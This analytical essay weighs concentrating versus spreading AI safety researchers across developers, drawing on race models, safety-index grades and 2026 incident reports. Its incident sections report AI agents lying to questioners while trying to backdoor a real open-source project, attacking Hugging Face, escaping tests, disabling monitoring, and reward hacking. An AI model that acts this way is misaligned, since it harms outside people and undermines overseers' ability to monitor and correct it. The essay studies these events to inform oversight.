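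## Is it safer to concentrate safety resources or to spread them?

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each have an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and six safety teams must choose between them. These numbers are invented. The totals below add the two risks, which slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe.

Suppose developers A and B each start with an 8% risk, and each of six safety teams halves whatever risk its developer still has. Three teams at each developer would cut both risks to 1%, for a total of 2%. If all six teams joined A, its risk would fall to about 0.1% but B's would stay at 8%, for a total of 8.1%. The sixth team would remove only an eighth of a percentage point at A, but four points as the first team at B.

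But safety work may need a minimum number of people to be effective. If a developer's risk stays the same with fewer than four teams and falls to 0.5% with four or more, a 3–3 split leaves the total risk at 16%, while a 6–0 split cuts it to 8.5%.

| Split of the six teams | Each team halves the remaining risk | Four teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 2% | 16% |
| 4–2 | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| 5–1 | 4.25% | 8.5% |
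| 6–0 | 8.1% | 8.5% |

The answer depends on how safety work reduces risk. Someone who doesn't know which column applies should probably choose the 4–2 split, because it is nearly best in the first column and tied for best in the second.

In the second column, concentration is safer only because teams are scarce. With eight teams, a 4–4 split would leave a 1% risk, while an 8–0 split would still leave 8.5%.

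Some safety work has diminishing returns, and some needs a minimum number of people to be effective. Searching for flaws is probably the first kind. The METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's internal systems found several, but a tenth person would presumably have found fewer new ones. Watching a company's AI agents around the clock is more like the second kind. A week has 168 hours, so one monitoring post needs at least five people working 40 hours each. Three people would leave it empty for 48 hours a week, and an attacker who can choose when to strike would need only one of those hours.

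### When developers learn from each other

We have assumed so far that neither developer learns anything from the other's teams. Now let φ be the fraction of a team's work that the other developer can also use, for example because the team publishes its methods. If *n*ᴀ teams work at A and *n*ʙ at B, A benefits from the equivalent of *n*ᴀ + φ*n*ʙ teams.

When each team halves the remaining risk, sharing makes the split matter much less. With φ at one half, a 3–3 split gives each developer the benefit of 4.5 teams and leaves a total risk of about 0.7%. A 6–0 split gives B the benefit of three teams and leaves a total risk of about 1.1%. The difference is less than half a percentage point, compared with about six points without sharing.

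When a developer needs four teams, sharing can make it safer to spread them than to concentrate them. With φ at one third, a 3–3 split gives each developer the benefit of four teams, and the total risk falls from 16% to 1%. The risk under a 6–0 split is still 8.5%, because B has the benefit of only two teams. Once φ reaches two thirds, A's six teams give B the benefit of four, and the risk is 1% under either split.

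Published methods spill over easily to other developers, but a security patch for one company's servers or an engineer's night shift does not. A publication embargo like DeepMind's lowers φ if it covers safety research. A large group might also discover methods that small groups never would. If so, it would be best to concentrate the researchers and let them publish.

A developer with no safety staff would struggle to apply anyone else's methods. B's first safety team may therefore be worth more than the research it produces, because it can also apply A's published work.

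### When one developer is likely to get there first

Perhaps only the first developer to reach dangerous capabilities can cause the catastrophe. If A gets there first with probability *p*, the risk is *p* times A's risk plus (1 − *p*) times B's. When each team halves the remaining risk, the best number of teams for A is

*n*ᴀ = 3 + ½ log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.8, A should get four teams and B two, even though A is four times as likely to be first. When a developer needs four teams, the choice of developer matters much more. Sending all six to A leaves 2%, while sending all six to B leaves 6.5%.

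This calculation assumes that the size of a developer's lead doesn't affect how careful it is. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate a well-known race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which it does. Each developer has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Let *e* measure how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second developer. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety is

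*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With *e* at 0.4, a lead of 0.1 gives a 25% chance of avoiding disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives 75%, because a leader far enough ahead can be careful and still win. This supports concentrating resources in the leading developer, including safety researchers if their work also makes its AI more capable. But the model assumes that all developers care equally about disaster, so it doesn't distinguish between a careful leader and a reckless one.

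### Could it be better to help the less careful developer?

Helping the more careful of two developers seems obviously right, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that it can backfire. They studied the price of computing power. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster costs everyone. Let *Xₚ* be the computing power a developer spends on performance and *Xₛ* the amount it spends on safety. Performance *P* and the odds *S* that the developer avoids disaster are

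*P* = *BXₚ*^β and *S* = *AXₛ*^α *P*^(−θ).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of research are, while α and β measure how strongly each responds to more computing power. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 10 to 1. If it doubles its spending on both kinds of research, its odds improve to about 14 to 1 when θ is 0 but worsen to about 7 to 1 when θ is 2.

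Jensen and colleagues then made one developer more careful by doubling the loss it expects from a disaster, and halved the price of computing power for one developer at a time. When either developer could cause the disaster and θ was low, total safety was higher if the less careful developer got the discount.

If the careful developer gets a discount, the careless one cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer's own safety spending may not make up for this. If the careless developer gets the discount instead, it gains a lead and can put more into safety, while the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

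At higher θ the answer depends on the other parameters. Helping the careful developer works better only with some combination of the following:

- safety research is productive (high *A*) but responds weakly to more computing power (low α);
- performance research is unproductive (low *B*) but responds strongly to more computing power (high β);
- computing power is expensive without the discount.

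The same pattern holds if only the winner can cause a disaster, but helping the careful developer can also work better when θ is near zero, α is low and β is high.

The result also depends on what "careful" means. A developer may be careful because it thinks safety is harder to achieve than its competitor does. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree enough, the discount should go to the developer that thinks safety is harder. If they disagree only a little, it may be safer to give the discount to the other one. A very large discount for either developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the developer that receives it can spend freely on safety once its competitor can no longer compete. This assumes that the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance.

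Jensen and colleagues based these conclusions on numerical solutions of the model for many parameter values, and they acknowledge that these are not mathematical proofs. They modelled computing power rather than labour partly because developers can adjust it more easily when its price changes. Applying their results to safety researchers is therefore a shaky inference. A developer can use cheap computing power to improve performance, which is what threatens its competitor in the model. An interpretability researcher is much harder to reassign, so hiring her should put less pressure on competitors, unless her work frees other people or makes the product better.

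The model fits deployment contracts better, because a developer can spend the revenue on anything. A government that favors a slightly more careful developer could in principle make that developer's competitors more reckless.

### How the race changes the answer

All safety researchers could work at one developer while ten others continue to race, so concentrating researchers is different from concentrating the industry. In the models below, the number of developers and how they respond to one another matter at least as much as which developer has the best safety staff.

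*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

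A toy version, simpler than theirs, shows how this can happen. *N* firms share a pool of resources *R* equally. Firm *i* spends *xᵢ* on speed and the rest of its share on safety, and *X* is the total that all firms spend on speed. A firm's chance of coming first is *xᵢ*/*X* and the chance of catastrophe is *X*/*R*. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 0.25. Firm *i* therefore expects

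(*xᵢ*/*X*)(1 − *X*/*R*) − 0.25*X*/*R*.

If every firm makes its best choice given what the others do, the share of the pool that goes to speed is (*N* − 1)/(1.25*N*).

| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 60% | −0.05 |

With four firms, each firm expects to lose by racing. But a firm that spent nothing on speed while the other three kept racing would expect to lose more (0.11), so it races too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number of firms in their model. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms facing a catastrophe regardless "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

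In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical value. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Firms in the model can spend these resources on either speed or safety, so it is little help in deciding which firm should employ people who do only safety work.

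In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *b*.

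The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In the simplest case, the danger is a constant rate λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − *g*)*a*, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down for a while. Between these values, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.

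When *a* = 2, *b* = 1, λ = 0.9 and *g* = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are possible. If safety research speeds up and *g* rises to 0.6, the upper cut-off falls to 0.8 and perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research can therefore encourage restraint as well as make models safer.

But in this model *g* comes from outside the firms and benefits both equally, so it doesn't matter which firm employs a safety researcher unless the choice affects how fast safety knowledge grows overall. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out harm to people outside the firms, and note that firms that cared about it would be more willing to slow down.

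A firm that secretly works at full speed for six months while its rival keeps to half speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could help the rival find out sooner. Each firm would need to trust that somebody was watching the other, so it may be worth spreading evaluators across firms even if it is worth concentrating researchers.

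Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a similar race among three developers. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power it devotes to capability research, while safety research always gets 5%. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three.

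In the main scenario, the developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they were all bound by the rule that maximizes their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. A racing developer is so impatient because one more month of delay has to reduce the total hazard by a large amount before it is worth accepting. With *N* developers, that amount is

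*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps a developer win the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. In Gan's scenario this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. For the industry as a whole it is only 0.25%, because some developer wins the prize whatever the speed.

If one developer alone slows to the coordinated pace, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve, but it is still very large for one company if the scenario is roughly right.

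The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations, not estimates. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 points instead of 69. The model gives every developer the same fixed share of safety research, so it can't compare a 3–3 split with a 6–0 split. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and reports checking the results.

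### Join the careful developer, or go where safety is weakest?

Researchers who care about safety can strengthen the developer they think is most careful, often Anthropic, or go to one where safety is weaker.

The best argument for going where safety is weaker is that the first few people there can reduce risk the most. Suppose six safety teams are divided between a careful developer with a 2% risk and a careless one with a 14% risk, and each team halves the remaining risk at the developer it joins. Total risk is lowest, at about 1.4%, when two teams join the careful developer and four join the careless one. If all six join the careful developer, total risk is about 14%. Researchers who choose employers by mission will tend to gather at the careful developer anyway, so an additional researcher is less valuable there.

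The best argument for joining the careful developer is that it may be the first to reach dangerous capabilities. In the same example, if it is four times as likely as its competitor to get there first, and only the first to get there can cause a catastrophe, an even 3–3 split is best. The careful developer may also be more willing to act on what its researchers find.

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, objects that the need to stay ahead speeds up the race. A developer that justifies its existence by being the most careful of the leading developers has to remain among them, so it must release better models whenever a competitor catches up. Its competitors then do the same. Its safety staff may make each model safer while also helping more dangerous models arrive sooner.

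The strongest reply is that the race would continue without the careful developer, and a less careful one would lead it. The race model that Bova and colleagues restate shows when this reply holds. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and *e* is still 0.4. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 75%. If the leader drops out, the next developer leads by only 0.1 and the chance falls to 25%.

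But if the capabilities are 0.65, 0.6 and 0.3, the first developer's narrow lead gives only a 12.5% chance of avoiding disaster. If the first developer drops out, the second leads by 0.3 and the chance rises to 75%. In that case Zarkesh is right, and the careful developer is making things worse by competing so closely. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far ahead the careful developer is and whether it would spend its lead on safety. If it cares much more about avoiding disaster than its competitors do, as its supporters believe, the argument for staying is stronger than it is in this model.

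Gan's calculations roughly estimate how much racing might offset safety work. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and nobody changes speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But racing developers speed up because development is safer, so the risk falls only to 66%. This offsets about a quarter of the gain, and up to about a third when safety research improves further. The result supports Zarkesh's view of the direction of the effect, but it also suggests that safety research is still worth doing. The calculation leaves out any direct help that safety researchers give to capabilities, for example by making a model pleasant enough to attract millions of customers. If that help is large, the offset could exceed the gain.

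A careful leader might also lose little by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can either race at once or keep to a safe pace until the rival catches up. The firm earns about 1.5% less with the second option. A firm that cared even a little about other people might accept that loss, though the period of safety would be temporary.

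Some former employees of AI companies recommend neither concentrating safety resources nor spreading them. Fortune (2026) reports that people leaving these companies have asked former colleagues to consider whether to keep working on the technology. This makes more sense for people who make models more capable than for safety researchers, whose departure does little to slow development. According to the same article, Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher at OpenAI, favors both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all developers. In Gan's scenario, a common rule achieves almost four times as much as one developer's restraint, so researchers who persuade a reluctant employer to accept such a rule might do more good that way than through their technical work.

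### What can a safety researcher do at an unwilling employer?

The argument for working where safety is weakest depends on the employer acting on the safety team's recommendations. In the first example, a sixth team at A removes 0.125 percentage points of risk, while a first team at B removes four points if B adopts everything the team recommends. If the benefit is proportional to how much B adopts, the team does as much good at B as at A once B adopts about 3% of its recommendations. B therefore looks like the better choice even if it rejects most of them.

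But an unwilling employer chooses which 3%. It will probably accept a cheap filter that blocks embarrassing answers and reject a three-month delay that might prevent a disaster. Even OpenAI, which pays for a lot of safety research, didn't give Jan Leike's team the resources it had promised.

Mrinank Sharma had more success at Anthropic, at least by his own account. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*, his resignation letter lists among his achievements defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production". He counted the second as an achievement, which suggests that safety researchers can't assume their work will be used, even at a developer with a strong reputation for safety. Sharma led a team, and a junior researcher would presumably find it harder to get defences into production.

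Safety staff can also do harm by making a careless developer look responsible. If B adopts 10% of its first team's recommendations, the team removes 0.4 points of risk. But the team's presence may also reassure customers and regulators, which could lead B to take chances it would otherwise have avoided. If those chances add more than 0.275 points of risk, the team would have reduced risk more as the sixth team at A.

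Some safety jobs depend more than others on the employer's cooperation. A researcher who can publish may help other developers even if her own managers ignore her. Someone who builds safeguards needs engineers to install them, and someone who assesses whether a model is safe to release needs managers who will sometimes hold it back. An applicant who doubts an employer's commitment to safety should probably look for a research job that allows her to publish, and get that permission in writing.

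If safety work needs four teams at the same company to achieve anything, a single team at a company that researchers distrust is useless, however cooperative the company is. Three more teams would have to join it, and few researchers want to be the first to move there.

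## Do better-staffed and more closely evaluated developers have better safety records?

Anthropic and OpenAI employ many of the best-known safety researchers and have the closest arrangements with outside evaluators. If these resources improve safety, the two companies should have better safety records than their competitors. They get the highest grades for safety practices, but their models were also behind the best-known incidents of 2026.

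These facts conflict less than they seem to, because grades mostly reflect what a company does and discloses, while incident reports depend on what went wrong and whether anyone noticed.

### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weigh as they liked. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

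| Developer | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B− | yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D− | yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F | C− | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | C− | no |
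| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D− | F | no |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D− | no |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | no |

The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in one passage of text. The C is probably right, because the institute seems to round down. It gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, just short of a B− (2.7), and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+ (2.3).

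A high grade is poor evidence that outside evaluators make a company safer, because the experts count outside evaluation toward the grade. Three of the six risk assessment indicators concern outside review, outside testing and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey. The four that didn't answer are all among the bottom five, so a low grade may mean that a company is careless or merely secretive. Mistral, which makes open models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

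The grades for current harms come closest to measuring results, because they cover safety benchmarks and known incidents as well as policies. The grades for risk assessment depend partly on outside testing. With letters converted to points, the correlation between the two sets of grades is about 0.6 across all nine companies, but about −0.3 among the six below Google DeepMind. Z.ai and Alibaba, for example, failed risk assessment but did better than Meta on current harms. The positive correlation therefore comes entirely from the gap between the three leaders and the other six companies, which also differ in money, age and many other ways.

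Meta is a good example of why the number of outside evaluators is a poor measure of a developer's safety record. It told the institute that eight outside organizations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, had tested its latest flagship model or advised on its testing. It still got a D+ for risk assessment and a D− for current harms, where the experts criticized its record on children's safety.

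Staffing can't be compared in a similar way, because only Z.ai gave a number ("10+") when the survey asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which also failed on current harms. This is what one would expect if staffing matters, but xAI is only one company, and it didn't answer the survey.

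### What happens when models take the same test?

Giving every developer's models the same test avoids some of these problems, because a company can't raise its score by publishing more documents. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

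Neither company did better on everything. OpenAI's models also differed greatly from one another, although much the same safety staff presumably worked on all of them.

A newer set of tests shows the same pattern. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, the kind of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

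| Benchmark | Best result | Anthropic | Among the weaker results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 50.9% (xAI's Grok 4.7), 62.8% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | 2.3% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) | close behind Google | 94.3% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Google has the best result on prompt injection and one of the weakest on reward hacking, though with different models. Ranking developers by safety would require deciding which failure matters more and which model represents each company.

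OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results for reward hacking, and open models generally did worse. The developers with the most safety researchers and evaluators seem to release models that behave better on these tests, but they also have more money and computing power. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

### The UK's test in July

The UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated company networks between July 25 and 28. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, to measure the models' raw abilities. Seven models took part, in 122 runs, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

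In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project and lied to people who questioned it. A bystander noticed and warned the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

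This result is surprising given the safety index, which gave Anthropic the highest grade. But comparing the models as 17 to 2 is misleading. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that the actions came from a few related sequences, mostly by one agent, and that the institute has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

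Counting runs is fairer than counting actions. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* puts the model's rate at 21% of runs. The other six models therefore had one such run in 79, or about 1%. If every run had been equally likely to include an unauthorized action, the chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten such runs would be about 1 in 3,000.

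That figure makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it overstates the evidence because the runs were not fully independent. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent in one run left its account details where agents in other runs could find and use them.

Even a real difference between the models might have little to do with Anthropic's safety staff. Anthropic sells Mythos 5, with restricted access, for cybersecurity work, so the model may be better and more persistent at hacking than most of the others. A weaker model might have stopped before it reached a real person. The test was also run with the filters off, which left out much of what a developer's safeguards team builds. It is therefore better evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves without those safeguards than of how safe Anthropic's products are.

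### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's lawsuit

OpenAI has the longer list of known incidents. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. In early August, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests, on the same day the UK institute reported its own incident (Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

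Anthropic's known incidents include one of those linked to Irregular's misconfigured tests, and Mythos 5's behaviour in the British exercise.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". Bonta blames the company's culture of putting growth ahead of safety. The state alleges that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

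OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

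Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. The Russian trade publication Sostav reported in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* that, days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had asked a court to halt further AI development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. But the problem could still be worse at OpenAI, and no other developer seems to have disclosed an incident as large as the attack on Hugging Face.

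Bonta called that attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

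Anthropic has no comparable published total, so the figure of 80 isn't enough to tell which company is safer. The figure also lacks a denominator, such as total hours of agent activity. Suppose one developer loses control of agents 80 times in 40 million hours of activity, and another does so 20 times in 5 million hours. The first has four times as many incidents but half as many per hour.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. A court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The state has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, either of which could cost the company far more.

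### Why closer scrutiny can make a record look worse

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One has a large monitoring team and outside evaluators who read its logs, and it detects 80% of its incidents. The other detects 30%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports eight incidents and the second reports three, even though the two developers are equally dangerous.

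The problem gets worse when scrutiny works. Let *I* be the true number of incidents and *d* the share that a developer detects, so that it reports *dI*. If new staff and evaluators raise *d* from 0.3 to 0.8, the number of reported incidents falls only if the true number falls by more than

1 − 0.3/0.8 = 62.5%.

A developer that cut its incidents from ten to five would report more of them, four rather than three, and its managers might conclude that the safety programme had failed.

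The effort put into finding incidents has changed a lot since July. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity more broadly, so some of the 80 incidents may have been found only because it looked harder. After its own incident, the UK institute scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations. Any problem it found there would worsen a developer's record for a period that had seemed free of problems.

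Evaluators can also cause incidents. The British exercise and Irregular's misconfigured tests both made it possible for agents to reach real systems. A developer not tested this way would have had no such incident to report, even though its models might behave just as badly if a customer gave them similar freedom.

### Which came first?

If careful developers attract more safety researchers, this selection effect can make safety staff look much more effective than they are. In a hypothetical group of 20 developers, ten are careful and ten are careless, and safety staff have no effect. Each careful developer has two incidents a year, and each careless one has ten. Eight of the careful developers and two of the careless ones have a large safety staff.

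The ten well-staffed developers then average 3.6 incidents and the ten poorly staffed ones average 8.4. This difference is entirely a selection effect, though it looks like a large benefit from hiring. A researcher could compare the careful developers among these 20 with each other and see that staffing made no difference. That isn't practical with nine real companies and no agreed measure of carefulness.

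Incidents also lead companies to hire and to invite evaluators. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and significantly more investment in stopping misbehaviour. In November, four months after the attack, it named four embedded assessors. At the end of 2026, the company with the largest known incident therefore also had the most embedded assessors, but this doesn't show that the assessors were ineffective, because they arrived after the incident.

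The order of events doesn't rule out a failure of outside evaluation in general, because METR had been testing OpenAI's models since 2023. Those tests mostly examined models close to release, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models in an internal test. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its latest model finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute's experts recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. They based this on evidence from before the attack, so the index did record a relevant weakness, even though it also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

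Comparing developers' safety records can also hide the benefit of safety staff, because competitors adopt the methods those staff publish and become safer too. A developer that weakens its commitments can likewise make its competitors less safe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause development near danger thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". If so, some of the harm from Anthropic's decision appears in other companies' records.

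### Faults found and releases delayed

Specific cases are more useful than rankings because they can connect a particular evaluator or team to a particular change. For example, METR found faults in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and CAISI found faults in ChatGPT Agent, though the developers' own staff might have found them later.

OpenAI gave the institute an example of a fault found inside the company. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for their written reasoning during training, because a model might learn to hide bad intentions rather than abandon them. In May it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models it had already released. It corrected the grading and, by its own account, found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI didn't say in its survey answer who noticed the mistake, but a company without people studying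 models' reasoning would probably have missed it.

The strongest evidence that evaluators have delayed a release comes from cases involving a government. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, less than three weeks later. OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9.

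These delays show that a government can affect when people get access to a model. It is less clear whether the assessments changed the models themselves. An evaluator like METR can't order a delay and has to persuade the developer, so the June restrictions are weak evidence about what METR could achieve.

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a safety researcher moving from one developer to another and then causing a specific release to change. Mrinank Sharma's claim that he helped put defences against bioterrorism into production at Anthropic comes fairly close, but it is about his work there, not the effect of a move. Developers would know of better examples, but they have little reason to publish one in which a new employee stopped a launch.

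### Has the gap between developers grown?

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* described a "clear and growing divide" separating Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the other companies the institute graded. The July 2026 grades suggest that the companies at the bottom have since fallen further. The five lower-ranked companies in both editions averaged 0.84 in July. Their December letter grades imply an average of at least 0.94, if the institute rounded down then too.

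The three leaders averaged 2.32 in July. Their December letter grades could mean an average anywhere from 2.20 to almost 2.57, so it is hard to tell from the letter grades alone whether they improved or declined. Unlike most of the lower group, Meta moved up, from sixth place to fourth.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh the first time it didn't answer the index's survey, so the missing response may explain some of the decline. But the institute's experts also criticized xAI for serious failures, including reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of minors, so its lower grade isn't due only to the missing response.

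Comparisons with 2024 are harder because the index has changed. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies, while the latest covers nine and adds indicators for incidents and military use. The order at the top has also changed, with Google DeepMind falling behind OpenAI in July 2025 (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*) and still behind a year later.

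A narrower gap between the leaders and their competitors wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer, because the gap will also shrink if the leaders keep weakening their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

The gap also depends on the risk. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and everyone else failed. One expert accused companies of marketing their models as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A customer worried about prompt injection has good reason to prefer Google's or Anthropic's latest models to Nvidia's, but there is much less evidence to guide someone worried about losing control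 of a far more capable system.

### The data that would answer the question

Answering this question would require developers to publish the monthly hours their staff spend on each kind of safety work, the dates outside evaluators arrived, and what those evaluators could see. They would also have to report incidents under a common definition and relative to how much they use their agents. The dates would let a researcher check whether incidents fell after new people arrived or led to their arrival.

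Reported incident counts can also be corrected for the share of incidents a developer detects. An evaluator could secretly plant 20 harmless imitations of incidents in a developer's systems. If the developer catches 12, it probably catches about 60% of real incidents of the same kind, so 30 reported incidents would suggest a true total of about 50.

Another method compares two searches. Suppose a developer's staff find 24 incidents and outside evaluators, working separately, find 15, of which ten are on both lists. The staff caught ten of the evaluators' 15, or two-thirds. If they caught the same share of all incidents, the true total is about

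24 × 15/10 = 36.

This estimate is too low if both groups tend to notice the same obvious incidents and miss the same subtle ones, which is likely when they use similar AI tools to search the logs.

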